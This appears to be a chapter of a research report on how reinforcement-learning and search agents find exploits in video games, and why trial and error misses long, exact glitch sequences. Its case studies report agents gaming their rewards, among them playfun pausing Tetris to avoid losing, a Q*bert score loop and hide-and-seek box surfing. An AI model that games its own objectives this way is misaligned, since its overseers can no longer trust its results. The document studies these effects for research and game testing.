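Save states and memory access can help both people and programs. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes playfun, a program that uses both to play Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) games.

Nobody tells playfun what winning means in a particular game. Murphy plays for a short while, and a companion program looks for bytes in memory that tend to go up as he makes progress. It compares several bytes in order of importance. For a world number *w* and a level number *l*, for example,

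(*w*₁, *l*₁) < (*w*₂, *l*₂) if *w*₁ < *w*₂, or if *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *l*₁ < *l*₂.

World 2-1 therefore counts as further along than World 1-4, even though its level number is lower. The program builds many such orderings and gives more weight to those whose values rose the most between the start and end of Murphy's recording.

playfun then searches for inputs that raise these values. A controller allows 256 button combinations per frame, so Murphy narrowed the search by cutting his own play into ten-frame pieces for the program to recombine. The program keeps 40 possible continuations, each 50 to 800 frames long. It tries various options for the next ten frames, returning to a save state each time, and checks how well the continuations would turn out after each. Then it commits to the best ten frames and starts again. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour to produce.

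In *Super Mario Bros.*, playfun exploited a bug in how the game detects stomps. Mario bounced off one Goomba and flew up toward the feet of another, which would normally hurt him. But his jump peaked just before they touched, so he was already moving downward. The game counts touching an enemy while moving downward as a stomp, even when the enemy is above Mario. The extra bounce carried him onto a platform he would otherwise have missed. The timing was tight, but Mario reached the platform well within the 800 frames, or about 13 seconds, that the program could look ahead.

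The program could also get stuck after pursuing a small, immediate gain. In World 1-2, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins, then kept jumping against a wall until time ran out. Minor bugs let the screen scroll slightly without real progress, and some counters in memory still went up, so the program scored staying there higher than turning back. One attempt used about a thousand hours of processor time and still got stuck. Mario left the ledge after Murphy fixed a mistake in his weighting of the orderings, so the objective was at least partly the cause.

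playfun also found loopholes that involved no bug. In *Tetris*, according to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, it dropped pieces as fast as possible because each one added a few points. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause.

### A million points in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the Atari 2600 console version. The agents received only the screen image as input and the game's score as their reward.

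The researchers used an evolution strategy, a simple optimizer from the 1970s. The agent is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which together form a list θ. In each round, the optimizer makes 798 copies of θ, adds random noise to each and has each copy play one game. It ranks the copies by score and moves θ toward the best 50:

θ_new = θ + σ(*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀).

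Here ε₁ is the noise that produced the best copy, ε₂ the noise that produced the second best, and so on, while σ sets the size of the changes. The weights *w* depend only on rank. Under the researchers' formula, the best copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight whether it won by ten points or by a million, so a single lucky game has a limited effect. Training strengthens a trick only if it keeps working in slightly different copies of the network.

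One network completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score climbed to almost a million before the time limit.

The trick was unreliable. The researchers tested the finished network in 30 games, varying only the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. They also trained three networks separately, each for ten hours on 400 processors. One averaged 263,242 points in the tests. The others averaged 16,673 and 5,137, too low for any of their games to have come near a million. Early in training, none of the three had averaged more than 8,000. The bug seems to have appeared in only one training run, and fairly late.

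Another solution was a loop much like the one in *CoastRunners*. When an enemy was right next to the agent, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the agent kept repeating the jump.

BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks, but some Atari players remembered seeing the blinking bug. In mckafka99's forum thread *Qbert infinite points* (2018), FujiSkunk recalled setting it off fairly often by moving the joystick while the game was adding up the end-of-level bonus. FujiSkunk usually died before getting any benefit and had never noticed the extra points. In LS650's thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), another player recalled seeing the bug once on a real console without knowing the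 cause. FujiSkunk also knew a way to lure the enemy off the pyramid without losing a life.

People had therefore encountered the bug, but nobody in these threads knew how to use it. The agent's run gave them a recording to copy, and within a month a player called gsampson35 had reproduced the trick on a console. The player followed the agent's path, pausing for a split second when the level ended and then moving along the bottom two rows.

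In July 2020, ChildOfCv suggested in LS650's thread that the cause may be an error in how the game writes to memory. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions for the objects on the pyramid, and the timer for the end-of-level bonus comes directly after that list in memory. An enemy snake named Coily sometimes moves two squares instead of one. If this takes him off the bottom of the pyramid as the level ends, the game may write his position past the end of the list and onto the timer. The timer would then never reach zero, and the bonus would never stop.

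ChildOfCv had not tested this theory. If it is right, the bug resembles the one in *The Lost Levels*, where a routine writes past the last enemy slot. But in *Q\*bert* the overwritten byte happens to produce points immediately, so an agent can benefit from the bug without any information about memory.

### Box surfing

Opponents can push an agent toward longer exploits. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents earned rewards for hiding and finding, but none directly for using objects.

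The hiders learned to build forts from boxes during a preparation phase. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then found a trick the researchers named box surfing. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then rides the box to the edge of the fort and jumps inside.

This works because the simulation lets an agent move a box while standing on it. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not foreseen this. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps. According to Baker in *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's summary of the project, agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

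Box surfing takes several steps, and a seeker that drags a box toward a ramp is no closer to seeing the hiders. But the seekers had already learned to climb ramps and jump into forts earlier in training, when those skills were enough to find the hiders, so they had to add only a few actions. A deep glitch usually has no easier version that would teach an agent most of the steps.

### The crash at the end of *Tetris*

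One program reached a serious bug by playing well for a long time. StackRabbit, written by the programmer Greg Cannon, plays the NES version of *Tetris* by searching over possible placements for each piece. Nintendo Life's *An AI Broke Tetris on NES and It's Compelling Viewing* (2022) dates Cannon's video of the program to the summer of 2021. Gizmodo reported that StackRabbit reached level 237 and scored 102,252,920 points in about an hour and five minutes. The game then crashed, which came as a surprise, according to an Ars Technica account that Edwards (2024) quotes.

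The crash comes from how the game calculates the score. biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash* (2023) explains that clearing a single line is worth 40 points times one more than the level number. The game works this out by repeated addition, so on level 99 it adds 40 points a hundred times. Around level 155, the additions take so long that the code that draws the picture interrupts them. According to negative-seven, in *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, that code and the code it interrupts use the same two bytes of memory for different purposes. The game can then jump to the wrong address and execute whatever is there. With careful preparation, a player can use this for ACE.

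StackRabbit played a modified version of the game, and a change to the scoring delayed the crash. According to biggieblog, this misled players about the crash for a long time. A TAS from the following year, *Submission #7624* (m_riss, 2022), also changed the scoring, using a patch that added a digit to the score. It crashed the game after 254,000 frames, but a judge at TASVideos found that the same inputs crash the original game about halfway through.

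Even so, StackRabbit's run came first and set off the human search. *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat 'Tetris'* (Hamilton, 2024) reports that players learned from the run that specific events could crash the game. They then compiled a large spreadsheet of the levels and conditions most likely to crash the original. On 21 December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson, known as Blue Scuti, became the first person to crash the unmodified game, at level 157. He had missed the most reliable trigger, entering level 155 by clearing a single line, because he cleared three. TAS authors have since reduced the time to about 33 minutes, judging by the comments on janus's *Submission #10117* (2025).

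StackRabbit did not exploit the crash, which ended its game and earned no points. People recognized that the crash was interesting, worked out what caused it and turned it into a goal.

### Agents built to test games

Game companies want agents that find bugs on purpose. An agent may miss bugs if it only tries to win, or if it only explores and never gets far enough to reach them. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and noted that some appear only after a player has completed difficult intermediate tasks. Their system, also called Wuji, uses RL and an evolutionary algorithm to train agents both to make progress and to visit new parts of the game.

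Wuji also uses four oracles, which are automatic checks for bugs. They can record a bug even if it brings the agent no reward. The researchers tested Wuji on one simple game and two commercial ones. In the commercial games, it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. The number of bugs doesn't show how long or exact the inputs were.

Researchers at Electronic Arts ran a more controlled test, presented at a 2020 conference and published as Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues' *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They built small test levels with known flaws. One had a wall that agents could walk through because it lacked collision detection, and another had five areas where a player would get stuck. The RL agents found such flaws, which shows that the method can work. But a character could encounter these flaws just by moving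 around, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents can find glitches that require several hidden conditions to be met first.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that automated and human testers can find different defects. A studio may therefore gain from using agents even when its human testers find deeper bugs.

### Twenty runs, two ways to score

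In their July 2026 ice hockey study, Fuchs and colleagues measured how narrow an ordinary RL search can be. The agent controls one attacker, who starts near the center line. It receives the positions and movements of the goalie, puck and net as numbers, and has roughly the controls and reaction speed of a human player. It gets a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and for taking shots with a good chance of scoring.

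The researchers first trained 20 agents independently, each from a different random starting point. Training took between 16 minutes and about two and a half hours per agent. Nine agents learned to score with a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven with a backhand shot from the right. RL is designed to find the behavior with the highest reward, so repeating the training mostly produced the same results. To find another exploit this way, a developer would have to fix these two weaknesses in the goalie and train again.

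The researchers' algorithm, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), removes the reward for known answers instead:

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90 percent of its attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average position of the shot and the most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list if the agent scores at least 10 percent of the time.
4. Train a new agent from scratch, but give it no reward for a strategy similar to one on the list. Then repeat.

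For a strategy *z*, the new agent's reward is

*r*(*z*) = 0 if *z* is similar to a listed strategy, and *r*(*z*) = the ordinary reward otherwise.

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than two meters apart. This rule applies only to the end of an attack, but it can affect the rest of the attack too. Two of the agents shot from almost the same place but approached it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

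In each of two experiments, the first ten agents found ten different strategies, including the two that ordinary training had found. Ten agents took 14 hours on a single computer. One experiment continued to 30 agents, which took 48 hours. By then, new strategies had become rare. Only 19 of the 30 agents passed the 10 percent threshold, including three of the last eleven.

The six matches with human testers' exploits came from the first RAID run, which used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The company doesn't reveal which strategies matched, so that players can't use them. The matches show that the method can reproduce part of the testers' work without instructions on what to look for, but not that it can find exploits the testers had missed.

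Some agents surprised the researchers by learning to get the puck into the goal without taking a shot. The program recorded strategies only when there was a shot, so at first it left these off the list. The researchers take this as evidence that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. That is a problem for a method that must define "different" in advance.

The two-meter rule has another weakness. One agent learned to shoot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two meters from the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying them. In an extreme case, an agent could divide its shots between two places so far apart that neither was near the average, and the next agent could learn exactly the same behavior.

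RAID also cannot distinguish an exploit from good hockey, so a person has to review each strategy. It cannot confirm that an exploit has been fixed either, so human testers still have to try the exploit. The two experiments did not find all the same strategies, which means a new run may miss an exploit by chance. Rerunning an old agent is also inconclusive, because a slight change in the goalie's behavior can make the agent fail even when the weakness remains.

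### How deep are these finds?

The table rates the main finds on the four properties of depth. The precision ratings are rough because few of the studies measured how many frames early or late an input could be.

| Find | Precision | Length | Hidden dependence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomp from below, *Super Mario Bros.* | High: Mario must already be falling | Two bounces | Little | Low: progress follows at once |
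| Endless bonus, *Q\*bert* | Moderate: 8 of 30 games succeeded | One level and a few jumps | Probably high | Low: points before and during the bug |
| Box surfing, hide-and-seek | Low | Several steps | Low | Moderate: no reward until the seeker finds a hider |
| Crash, modified *Tetris* | Unknown for this version | More than an hour | High: processor time | High for the crash, but points all the way there |
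| Goals against the goalie, *NHL 26* | Low enough for people to perform | One attack | Some: the goalie's rules | Low: rewards for approaching and shooting |

Most of the exploits that agents have found are close to ordinary play, bring a reward soon and work again when repeated. The hockey strategies fit this pattern best. A player who skates toward the goal and shoots is already close to one of them, and training can improve the details one attempt at a time. The enemy loop in *Q\*bert* also fits.

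The stomp from below barely meets the requirement that an exploit be repeatable, because Mario needed two Goombas in particular places and that may never have happened again. playfun could still use it because it was choosing inputs for a single playthrough. Once it had tested ten frames of input from a save state and found that they led somewhere good, the emulator would reproduce the result exactly. An RL agent normally has to learn behavior that works across many games, so a single success is much less useful to it.

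The endless bonus is evidence against the idea that agents find only simple glitches. Its mechanism may involve a write to the wrong place in memory, which is typical of deep glitches. But for an agent that sees only the screen and the score, the complexity of a glitch's cause matters less than the difficulty of triggering it. An agent can stumble on a deep glitch if the inputs are easy and the glitch yields many points. The same is true of the treasure room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the exploration program Go-Explore also exploited.

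Length alone isn't an obstacle either. StackRabbit played *Tetris* for more than an hour because each well-placed piece helped it survive and score, and the same tactics worked on level 230 as on level 30. Nothing similar guides a player to put a firebar in slot 4 or a fireball at position 129. None of these agents carried out a long series of exact steps that brought no reward until the end.

This evidence is biased toward exploits that researchers easily notice. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the *Q\*bert* bug after watching their trained agents play, and a score near a million is hard to miss. An agent could overwrite an unused byte in memory thousands of times during training unnoticed. Agents may therefore trigger the first step of deep glitches more often than the published cases suggest.

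## Why does trial and error miss long, exact sequences?

Suppose a glitch has *k* stages, and a random attempt gets through the first with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. A program that must complete every stage in one attempt succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so this blind search needs about

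1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

attempts. A program that can keep each completed stage and continue from there needs only about

1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*ₖ.

If each stage has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the totals are:

| Stages | Blind search | Search that keeps each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 trillion (10¹²) | 4,000 |

If an attempt takes ten seconds of play, 4,000 attempts take about 11 hours and a trillion take more than 300,000 years. A thousand computers, each running the game at a hundred times normal speed, would still need about three years. A fifth stage would raise that to 3,000 years, but the other program would need only another 1,000 attempts.

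To keep its progress after completing a stage, a program needs a way to return to the point it reached. Save states provide this, and Go-Explore uses them to search. The program also has to recognize that it has completed a stage worth keeping, which is much harder when a deep glitch gives no sign of progress until it works.

### The combination lock

RL theorists study this difficulty with a standard problem called a combination lock, which dates back to at least 1993. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof of how badly a common kind of agent does on it. In the paper's version, each episode lasts *H* steps, and the agent chooses one of *A* actions at each step. At each step in the first half, only one action keeps the agent on the right path, and any other takes it off the path for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect rewards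 only in the second half, and only if it is still on the path.

The agent uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, a rule known as ε-greedy. The proof has three steps:

1. All the estimates start at zero. An episode that leaves the path earns zero, so the estimates stay at zero afterward.
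2. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the right action, and its chance of choosing correctly *H*/2 times in a row is at most 1/*A*^(*H*/2).
3. It needs on the order of *A*^(*H*/2) episodes before it can start to learn.

With ten possible actions at each step, finding a sequence of twenty correct choices by random trial takes an average of 10²⁰ episodes. The agent learns nothing from the failures, so after a billion of them its estimates are exactly what they were at the start.

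*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the more general point that an algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all the right actions at once. Agents that play from the screen use neural networks instead of a table of estimates, but they still have this problem. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves a lower bound for ε-greedy agents that estimate values with more general functions.

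Jin and colleagues also show how to avoid the exponential cost. Their improved agent starts with high estimates instead of zeros. When it tries an action in some state for the *t*-th time, it adds a bonus to the estimate:

*b*ₜ = *c*√(*H*³ι/*t*),

where *c* is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The bonus shrinks as *t* grows. Actions that lead nowhere gradually lose their high estimates, while untried ones keep theirs, so the agent works its way along the path. The researchers prove that the cost then grows only as a power of *H*, *A* and the number of states *S*. The agent gets the benefit of keeping stages even though it always restarts from the beginning.

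This method relies on the agent being able to tell the states apart. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies locks whose true state the agent has to infer from varied observations. Under some assumptions about what the agent knows in advance, no algorithm can learn these locks efficiently. Separate proofs cover agents that can restart from a helpful range of situations and agents that can query a simulator about any state. So save states alone may not be enough when the important part of the state is hidden.

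A lock is a worst case for trial and error. In most of a game, a player who takes a wrong step can usually walk back, and many routes lead across a level. But the last part of an ACE glitch is quite like a lock, because a single wrong byte can crash the game.

### The odds for the *Lost Levels* payload

The payload in *The Lost Levels* fixes four bytes, which record the buttons on two controllers and the positions of two fireballs. If each byte had a uniformly random value when Mario took damage, all four would be right once in

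256⁴ = 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

attempts. That is only the chance for the payload. Each attempt would also need the glitched enemy to be in place.

Real play isn't uniformly random. Both controller bytes require pressing Up and Down together, so an agent that can't press opposite directions at once has no chance of producing them. Fireballs move steadily across the screen, which makes some pairs of positions far more likely than others.

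The figure also leaves out the wait for the damage, during which the player has to hold B and Select on controller 2. If no other combination worked and an agent chose that controller's buttons at random on every frame, its chance of getting through ten frames would be 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. An agent that tended to hold its buttons down would do much better.

Other payloads improve the odds. If *M* different combinations of the four bytes reached the ending, the average number of attempts would fall to 2³²/*M*, or about 4.3 million if *M* were 1,000. Nobody has published a count of these combinations, and some of the alternatives that alexyweb lists use different bytes altogether.

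The crash that LuigiSidekick set off by accident is far more likely than the payload, because it requires the glitched enemy but no particular fireballs, and almost any buttons on controller 2 will trigger it. It is unclear how many other players had set it off in the roughly 39 years since the game's release.

threecreepio didn't have to try billions of combinations to find the payload, because the code gives a target for each of the four bytes. Someone who knows the targets can get the bytes right one at a time. Even with random guesses, that would take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries instead of 4.3 billion. In practice the player simply presses the right buttons, and only the fireballs need adjusting.

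### Why reward gives no guidance

Training can improve an agent's behavior only if some attempts score higher than others, and completing only part of a deep glitch does not raise the score. If an agent playing *The Lost Levels* happened to overwrite the unused byte at $15, for example, it would score no higher than if it had not.

Even after an agent succeeds, it may give that success little weight. Many RL agents discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that is *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and a decision on every frame at 60 frames per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 percent of its value. A glitch worth 1,000 points would be worth 2.4 points at the start of the setup, less than a small bonus nearby. Jin and colleagues equate a discount factor with a planning horizon by setting 1 − γ = 1/*H*, which gives 100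 steps here, or less than two seconds. Designers can reduce the effect by raising γ or by using frame skip, which makes an agent act only every few frames.

A setup may also require the player to take damage, as in *The Lost Levels*, or to spend extra time, as with the 2026 *Super Mario Bros.* glitch. An agent that loses reward for damage or delay learns to avoid these steps, so training can lower the chances *p*₁ to *p*ₖ.

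This effect can be large. Suppose an ε-greedy agent has ten actions and takes a random one 10 percent of the time. If a setup needs an action that the agent has learned to avoid, the agent has only a 1 percent chance of taking it, compared with 10 percent for an agent that plays entirely at random. For three such actions in a row, the chance is one in a million for the trained agent and one in a thousand for the random one. However, the random agent would rarely reach World 8-4.

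An agent also tends to settle on the first exploit that earns points, as the *CoastRunners* agent did. Once it has a reliable source of points, it gives up the points it would have earned whenever it experiments, so more training mostly refines the exploit it already has.

### Novelty and the unseen byte

Exploration agents don't need points, but the first step in the *Lost Levels* glitch is a change in the value at memory address $15 from zero to $84. An agent that compares screens, like the early *Pokémon Red* program, normally gets no reward for that change.

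Saving progress doesn't solve this problem either. If a program groups its save states by what is on the screen, it will treat the state after the first overflow as a duplicate of an earlier one and may throw away the only save state from which the second overflow could do any damage. The crash after the second overflow might look new and earn an agent a reward, but the game can't continue from there, and the crash stops being new after a few repetitions.

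Letting the agent read memory and rewarding any change there doesn't solve the problem. The console's main working memory has 2,048 bytes, and the game changes some of them on every frame, including timers and the state of the random number generator. If any new combination of bytes counts as a new state, almost every frame is new, even when Mario stands still. The agent gets about the same reward for everything it does, so the reward can't guide its exploration. The bonus that Jin and colleagues describe fails in the same way, since it depends on the agent returning to states it can recognize.

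A designer could instead give a reward the first time each byte takes each value. There are 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 such events, and $15 changing to $84 is one of them. The agent would earn a reward for that change, but it would earn the same reward when a timer or an enemy's position reached a new value. It would also earn the reward for that change only once, although the glitch needs the changed byte, a full set of slots and a green Koopa all at the same time. Rewarding new pairs of values would cover part of that combination, but there are about 137 billion possible pairs.

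Software testers face a similar choice when they use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Many fuzzers measure an input's novelty by the code it makes the program execute. They keep inputs that reach new code and vary them further, which preserves completed stages.

This signal would be weak for the first overflow, because the game runs the same instructions as in any search for a free slot, with one extra pass through the loop. Some fuzzers do count repetition. AFL, for example, keeps an input if it runs the same branch of the code sufficiently more often than before (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*), but one extra pass may not be enough.

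*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) describes a compromise between tracking only the code and tracking all of memory. Its fuzzer identifies the variables that appear to record a program's state and looks for new sequences of their values. This could work well for a game's level number or Mario's power-up, but a tool looking for important variables would probably leave out an unused byte like $15.

### The cost of the next bug

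Fuzzing also offers measurements of how far extra computing power can take a largely random search. Böhme and Falk used data from almost three hundred open-source programs and two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, amounting to more than four years of processor time. They found two regularities:

- To find the *same* bugs twice as fast, a tester needs about twice as many machines.
- To find *more* bugs in the same time, a tester needs to multiply the number of machines for each additional one.

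Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to expose the same known vulnerabilities in one set of 25 programs from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of additional vulnerabilities. A straight line relating the number of additional vulnerabilities to the number of doublings explained more than 97 percent of the variation.

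In the researchers' example, a company running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines stops finding bugs, so it switches to 2.5 million machines and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in the same time, and might find fewer.

Their explanation starts from the same probabilities as the stage calculation. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of different bugs after *n* inputs is

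*S*(*n*) = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ] + ….

Each term stays near zero until *n* reaches about 1/*pᵢ*, and then rises quickly to one. If each bug is half as likely as the one before, doubling *n* makes roughly one more bug likely to be found. Böhme and Falk point out that this pattern fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one remains.

The computing power needed could rise even more steeply for deep glitches. If a blind search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through each stage, each extra stage makes the search a thousand times less likely to hit the glitch on a given try. Going from three stages to four would then take about ten doublings of computing power instead of one. This is only an extrapolation, because the study mostly covered programs such as file readers and network software, and the researchers didn't measure how many steps each bug required.

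Another limitation of the study is that the researchers didn't run thousands of machines. They took recordings of ordinary fuzzing and divided the times, so that an event after 64 minutes on one machine counted as an event after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a small experiment on sharing, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their useful inputs did little better than 32 that saved none at all. Much of the benefit of running many machines therefore came from sharing these inputs.

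### Later tests

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, ran a fuzzer on up to 128 processor cores and compared it with a single core given the same total computing time. Their system found 9 percent more paths through the tested programs when both had 4 core-hours, and 28 percent more when both had 128 core-hours. The simple theory doesn't predict this, and they write that it "might threaten" the law.

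Their results weaken the claim that Böhme and Falk's calculation is always optimistic, but new discoveries still take much more computing time. With 32 times the computing time, UniFuzz found between 1.3 and 4.6 times as many paths, depending on the program. In some programs, such as the font library *freetype*, later doublings added more paths than earlier ones, which is better than the law predicts. In others, such as *re2*, the gains shrank. The researchers think the advantage comes from how AFL divides its computing time. It spends more time on an input that has just led to a new path, and machines working in parallel can give that extra time to several promising inputs at once.

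Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, ran thirty week-long tests on each of five programs to study how quickly discovery slows down. When they plotted the estimated rate of new code coverage against time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly along a straight line, so the rate is close to *C*/*t*ᵃ for some constants *C* and *a*. This supports the general picture of falling returns, but it matches Böhme and Falk's law, in which total coverage grows with the logarithm of time, only if *a* is 1. If *a* is smaller, coverage grows faster than that, and if it is larger, coverage eventually levels off.

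Over longer periods, the results are less clear. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that repeatedly fuzzes open-source projects. Fuzzing found a bug in about 36 percent of projects in the first session and 20 percent in the second. The rate fell below 5 percent by session 26 and then stayed around 2 percent for thousands of sessions. This isn't a clean test of the law, because developers keep changing the code. Some of the later finds are probably new bugs rather than old ones that took years to reach.

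Discoveries can also come in bursts. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that many projects went through long quiet periods followed by a rapid run of bugs. Böhme and Falk also saw a sudden jump in coverage in the program *libxml2*. Bursts may happen because a fuzzer sometimes gets past a difficult check and can then reach a new part of the program. If so, a long period without new bugs is weak evidence that none remain.

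The slowdown also depends on how a program chooses its inputs. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models bug discovery with a number α for how much harder each bug is to find than the last. In the model, a simple fuzzer that alters inputs blindly stops finding bugs after a few months, while more "creative" methods continue for at least ten years. *FunFuzz* (2026) provides some experimental support. At the end of its 24-hour test, a fuzzer guided by a language model was still finding new failures in a widely used compiler, after an older tool had stopped making progress.

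Reading the code can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds much more than adding machines can raise the number of attempts. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) uses language models to find suspicious places in a program's code, then directs a fuzzer toward them. It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects already in OSS-Fuzz, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed 26.

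## How much of the gap comes from the agents' set-up and an uneven comparison?

An agent cannot find a glitch that its controls or its copy of the game make impossible. Researchers usually connect agents to a game through extra software, which determines which buttons an agent can press, how often it can press them and when an attempt ends. Most of these restrictions make training faster or results easier to compare, but nearly all also exclude some deep glitches.

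### Timing

Frame skip, which repeats each of an agent's actions for several frames, makes learning much easier. If an agent has ten possible actions, one second of play at 60 frames per second allows 10⁶⁰ different input sequences. Choosing an action only every fifth frame cuts that to 10¹².

An agent that acts every five frames can't press a button for a single frame or press different buttons on two successive frames. It therefore can't perform the 2026 Mario glitch, in which the player enters twelve instructions on twelve successive frames. The *Lost Levels* glitch would still be possible, but the buttons have to change just as Mario takes damage, and the agent can change them on only one frame in five.

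The Mario AI competition limited agents to 25 decisions a second, or one every 2.4 frames of the original game. Cook and colleagues explain that researchers usually base such a rate on a reasonable reaction time, because more frequent decisions would slow the program down.

Fuchs and colleagues had another reason for the limits in their hockey study. They wanted people to be able to repeat whatever the agents found, so the agents acted only every five frames, and the software smoothed the movements of the controller's two sticks using a moving average with a factor of 0.2. If this factor is the weight of the newest command, as is usual, an agent that switched from full left to full right would not get the stick past the center until its fourth decision, 15 frames after the first.

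This suits a studio that worries about what its customers can exploit, but it excludes anything only a TAS can do. That category can shrink over time. Cook and colleagues note that players once thought many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks required a TAS, and later learned to perform some of them live.

Atari researchers often add another obstacle called sticky actions, where the game sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues introduced sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) because the emulator is deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorizing a single list of button presses. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) sets the probability of a repeat at 25 percent, and sticky actions are still the default in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024).

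If a glitch needs *n* button changes at exact moments, the probability that all of them take effect on time is 0.75ⁿ. That is about 3 percent for twelve changes and about one in three trillion for a hundred. An agent can still perform a short exact sequence by trying repeatedly, if a mistake doesn't crash the game, but a long one is practically impossible. Sticky actions would also have disrupted playfun's stomp from below, which depended on exact playback.

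### Buttons, menus and controllers

Many Atari studies gave agents only the "minimal useful action set", the actions that have an effect in the game being played. Machado and colleagues recommended the full set instead. A button that seems useless in ordinary play may still change a byte in memory that a deep glitch depends on. The *Lost Levels* payload, for example, requires pressing Select on one controller and Up and Down together on both, which a player has little reason to do during a level.

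Fuchs and colleagues gave their agents four buttons, a trigger and the two sticks, but allowed at most one button or trigger at a time. The agents could not have found an exploit that needed two buttons at once. According to Cook and colleagues, the best solvers for *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, ignore the player and treat the game as a problem of moving boxes. These solvers cannot find a bug in how the player moves.

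Agents often can't use menus either. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* open the graphics settings several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues knew of no game-playing agent that had ever had access to a game's settings. An agent without a pause button couldn't perform Mugg's pause glitches in *Super Mario Land 2* and *Trip World*. An agent that can only press controller buttons can't reset the console, as the 2026 Mario glitch requires, or swap cartridges.

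Both the *Lost Levels* glitch and the 2026 Mario glitch use the second controller, although only one person is playing. An agent with a single controller can't perform either glitch the way players do.

Giving agents every button on both controllers would remove this obstacle but give them far more inputs to search. Two Nintendo controllers with eight buttons each allow 65,536 combinations on every frame. Over ten frames, that makes about 10⁴⁸ sequences, compared with about 60 million for an agent with six sensible actions. Agents could then perform some glitches that were impossible with fewer buttons, but an agent pressing buttons at random would be very unlikely to find them.

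### Different games and early endings

Researchers often use a version of a game rewritten for research, because most commercial games don't let a program quickly restart or test an action in advance. The *Pac-Man* rewrite without the original's kill screen is one example. A rewrite can have its own bugs, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena did. But it stores its data differently, so it excludes every glitch that depends on how the original arranges its memory, including all ACE.

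Smaller changes to a game can matter too. In a modified *Tetris*, StackRabbit reached a later crash than players of the original do. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find places where the racing game *SuperTuxKart* slows down. They used a version without the latest updates, with shadows and dynamic lighting turned off, and they warn that the slow places they found may not matter in the real game.

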